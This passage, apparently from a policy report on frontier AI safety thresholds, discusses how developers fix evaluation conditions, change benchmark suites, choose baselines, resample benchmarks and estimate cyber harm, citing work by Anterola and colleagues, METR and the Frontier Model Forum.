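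Anterola and colleagues cite a METR comparison of twelve developers' safety policies, nine of which had requirements for how often to evaluate models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all twelve had a process for updating the policy.

### Rules for changing a suite

#### Fixing the test conditions

A threshold can survive a change of suite only if outsiders know which suite it originally referred to. The developer should therefore name the suite and its version, along with the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts.

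Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that a model crosses by completing TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, within 100 million tokens. The evaluator has to use a fixed scaffold and announce the number of attempts beforehand. The token limit matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time under one limit might succeed under a higher one.

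The number of attempts also affects the date at which a model is judged to cross a threshold. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 26% would also fail all ten about 5% of the time. With more attempts, Opus 4.6 might have crossed the proposed threshold on February 5, 2026, 61 days before Mythos Preview.

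Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky success isn't enough to cross the threshold. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because a single success always puts the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 1% would mean at least two successes in ten. GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice, and Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, would both still cross the threshold.

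#### Introducing new tests

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically create harder variants or find new tasks when benchmarks stop distinguishing between models. If a developer chooses the new tests after seeing a model's results, it can choose ones that the model fails. It should therefore announce any added tests and the new cut-off before testing the model. This can delay the response to an unexpected ability, because the developer can't immediately count a new test formally toward the threshold. It can still treat the result as a reason for precaution.

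Faulty tasks need an exception, since nobody benefits from keeping an impossible task. The developer can correct them at once, as long as it publishes the correction and rescores earlier models.

Running the old and new suites on the same models shows whether the cut-off has to change. The developer can rescore several earlier models that are still available, particularly ones near the cut-off, and use linking to convert the old score to the new suite's scale. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per measurement, rescoring seven models one after another would take 7 to 14 weeks.

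While both suites are in use, the developer could act as soon as a model crosses the threshold on either one, so that adding a harder suite can't postpone a crossing. This raises the risk of false alarms, but only until the developer has enough results on both suites to retire the old one.

Keeping some old tasks private as a link to the new suite is better than keeping the whole old suite unchanged. An unchanged suite would also prevent postponement, but it would eventually saturate, and developers could train models to do well on it. If a model does much better on the old tasks than its results on the new ones predict, the evaluator should investigate whether the old tasks have leaked into its training data. The model may also really be better at that kind of task, so the gap isn't proof of a leak.

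The developer should publish the crossing dates from both suites, even if only one date triggers safeguards. METR already publishes old and new scores for some models, and readers can work out both dates from these. With both dates, readers could distinguish a change in the models from a change in the measurement.

### A fixed baseline for the pace of progress

A developer who sets a threshold on the pace of progress has to fix the baseline period. Suppose the pace rises by 50% every year. It is then always 1.5 times the previous year's pace, so it never reaches a threshold of twice the previous year's. If the baseline is a fixed starting year instead, the pace doubles after about 1.7 years and reaches five times the original after about four.

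The developer should fix the baseline period but recalculate the pace for that period whenever the suite changes, so that it measures both the baseline and the recent pace on the same suite. A developer that instead compared METR's doubling time since 2023 on the new tasks with the figure on the old ones would find progress 1.26 times as fast, although the difference came mainly from the measurement.

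The choice of baseline period can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. On METR's new suite, horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. This is 2.2 times the pace since 2019 but only 1.5 times the pace since 2023, so progress exceeds a twofold threshold with the first baseline but not with the second. Both baselines overlap with the period since 2024, which makes the differences look smaller than they would with separate periods. Anterola and colleagues consider either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone as the baseline. The longer period gives a more precise trend, while the shorter one probably gives a faster pace and therefore a later crossing.

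Even with a fixed period, if a better scaffold helps both old and new models, the developer has to rerun the old ones to keep the comparison fair, and some may no longer be available. Anterola and colleagues also want evaluators to check how new benchmarks affect the result whenever they add them.

### A range of dates instead of one

A developer could also report how the crossing date varies with the choice of benchmarks. It would draw benchmarks at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, until it had as many as the original suite. It would then refit the index, find the first model above the cut-off and record that model's release date. Repeating this many times would give a probability for each date.

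For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below an illustrative threshold of 150 on the public ECI. If resampling raised and lowered its score equally often, Anthropic would cross the threshold on November 24, 2025, in roughly half of the resampled versions. In most of the others, it would cross 73 days later, when it released Opus 4.6. Reporting both dates with their probabilities would be more informative than choosing one because of such a small difference.

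Developers could adopt a rule of acting when at least 5% of the resampled suites show a crossing. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, this means acting when the score is 3.3 points below the threshold. The error allowance in the safety margin is also 3.3 points, so a developer that used this rule and added the allowance would count the same error twice.

Resampling has to draw benchmarks in related groups, since ten similar coding tests don't provide ten independent measurements. Anthropic's checks, which keep 80% of the benchmarks each time, would probably give too narrow a range of dates. Even well-designed resampling can't account for skills that no benchmark in the suite tests. A suite made only of coding benchmarks could give a narrow range of wrong dates for a biology threshold.

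Anterola and colleagues suggest a trigger of this type for biological weapons. They would have experts estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chance of completing each stage of an attack, then simulate many possible combinations. One possible version, a cautious one, would trigger safeguards if as few as a tenth of the simulations showed at least a doubling in the overall chance of success.

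The improvement would also have to come mainly from acquiring materials, preparing the weapon or delivering it, because models already do very well on written questions about planning. Nobody can apply this trigger yet, because the necessary expert estimates don't exist.

### Agreement between independent suites

Requiring two suites to agree that a model has crossed a threshold reduces false alarms but misses dangerous models more often. If the suites' errors are independent, and each suite raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real crossing 90% of the time, requiring agreement lowers the false alarm rate to 0.25% and the detection rate to 81%.

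Requiring both suites to agree also delays the response. If both suites give the right date on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 60 days, the later date comes an average of 34 days after the true one, and the earlier date an average of 34 days before it. A developer could start preparing safeguards at the earlier date and declare a crossing at the later one. A false alarm from one suite would then cause some unnecessary preparation but wouldn't restrict a model's users.

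The suites have to be independent. A developer that wanted to check METR's time horizons against the ECI, for example, should first remove the horizons from the index. Suites with different tasks can still use the same scaffold or rest on the same mistaken view of which skills matter. Outside evaluators should run at least one suite, since a developer could otherwise postpone a crossing by choosing a second suite that models are unlikely to pass.

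Cybersecurity may not yet have two suitable suites. Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench because models score about 93% on it. Models can still improve on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, but it measures only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues chose TLO as their main measure because it covers a whole attack and no model completed every attempt, though nobody had independently replicated its results.

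### Thresholds on estimated harm

A threshold can be stated in terms of harm, without reference to a test suite. A threshold of a billion dollars of extra damage a year, for example, means the same thing after a developer replaces its benchmarks. But it is difficult to work out how much damage a test score implies.

Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks by applying their expected-harm formula (attempts $N$ times chance of success $P$ times harm per success $h$) to ten types of attack and subtracting the harm expected without AI:

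$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left(N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^0 P_j^0 h_j^0\right)$$

In practice, their estimates count only the extra attacks that AI makes possible. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 5,000 with it. They assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview completed TLO in six of ten attempts. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is $12 billion a year.

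The table gives the total for public access to models with different TLO results.

| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that California's SB-53 treats as catastrophic. All three totals are far higher, even the one for a model that never completes the test. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which TLO doesn't measure. Changing the cyber range would therefore have almost no effect on whether a model crosses a $1 billion threshold, but mainly because the result depends on assumptions about other attacks.

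These assumptions are weak. Anterola and colleagues warn that their values are illustrative and need independent validation before anyone uses them for release decisions. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that existing harm would total the $500 billion a year estimated for global cybercrime. Across the 90% interval of that estimate, public access to Mythos Preview would add between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

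The conclusion about public access holds despite that uncertainty, but the one about restricted access is less certain. With access limited to trusted users, the central estimate is $0.32 billion, and it would pass $1 billion if the restrictions let through a little over three times as much harm as assumed. Anterola and colleagues give no measurements to support their figures for how well restrictions work. To check those figures, an auditor would need to know how often attackers get past identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards.

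Their estimate also leaves out the benefits to defenders, which the Frontier Model Forum thinks developers should consider when they set cyber thresholds. If AI-assisted defence prevented three quarters of the extra harm from phishing, email fraud and other simpler attacks, the total for Mythos Preview would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The lower total would still be well above $1 billion, but it could change the crossing date for a higher threshold.

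Anterola and colleagues use the dollar estimate to explain why a successful attack on TLO is worrying, not as their trigger. They propose the first complete attack as the lowest level of their threshold. This avoids disputes about the value of each input, but makes the crossing date depend on one cyber range again. Gekker and colleagues also prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to settle before testing.

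A harm estimate could still help a developer choose an equivalent cut-off when it changes suites, but only if the developer recalculates how test scores relate to real attacks. Suppose a harder range replaced TLO and Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts instead of six. Putting the new success rate into the unchanged formula would halve the estimated harm from the two types of attack that depend on TLO, from $18 billion to $9 billion, although the model would be just as dangerous.
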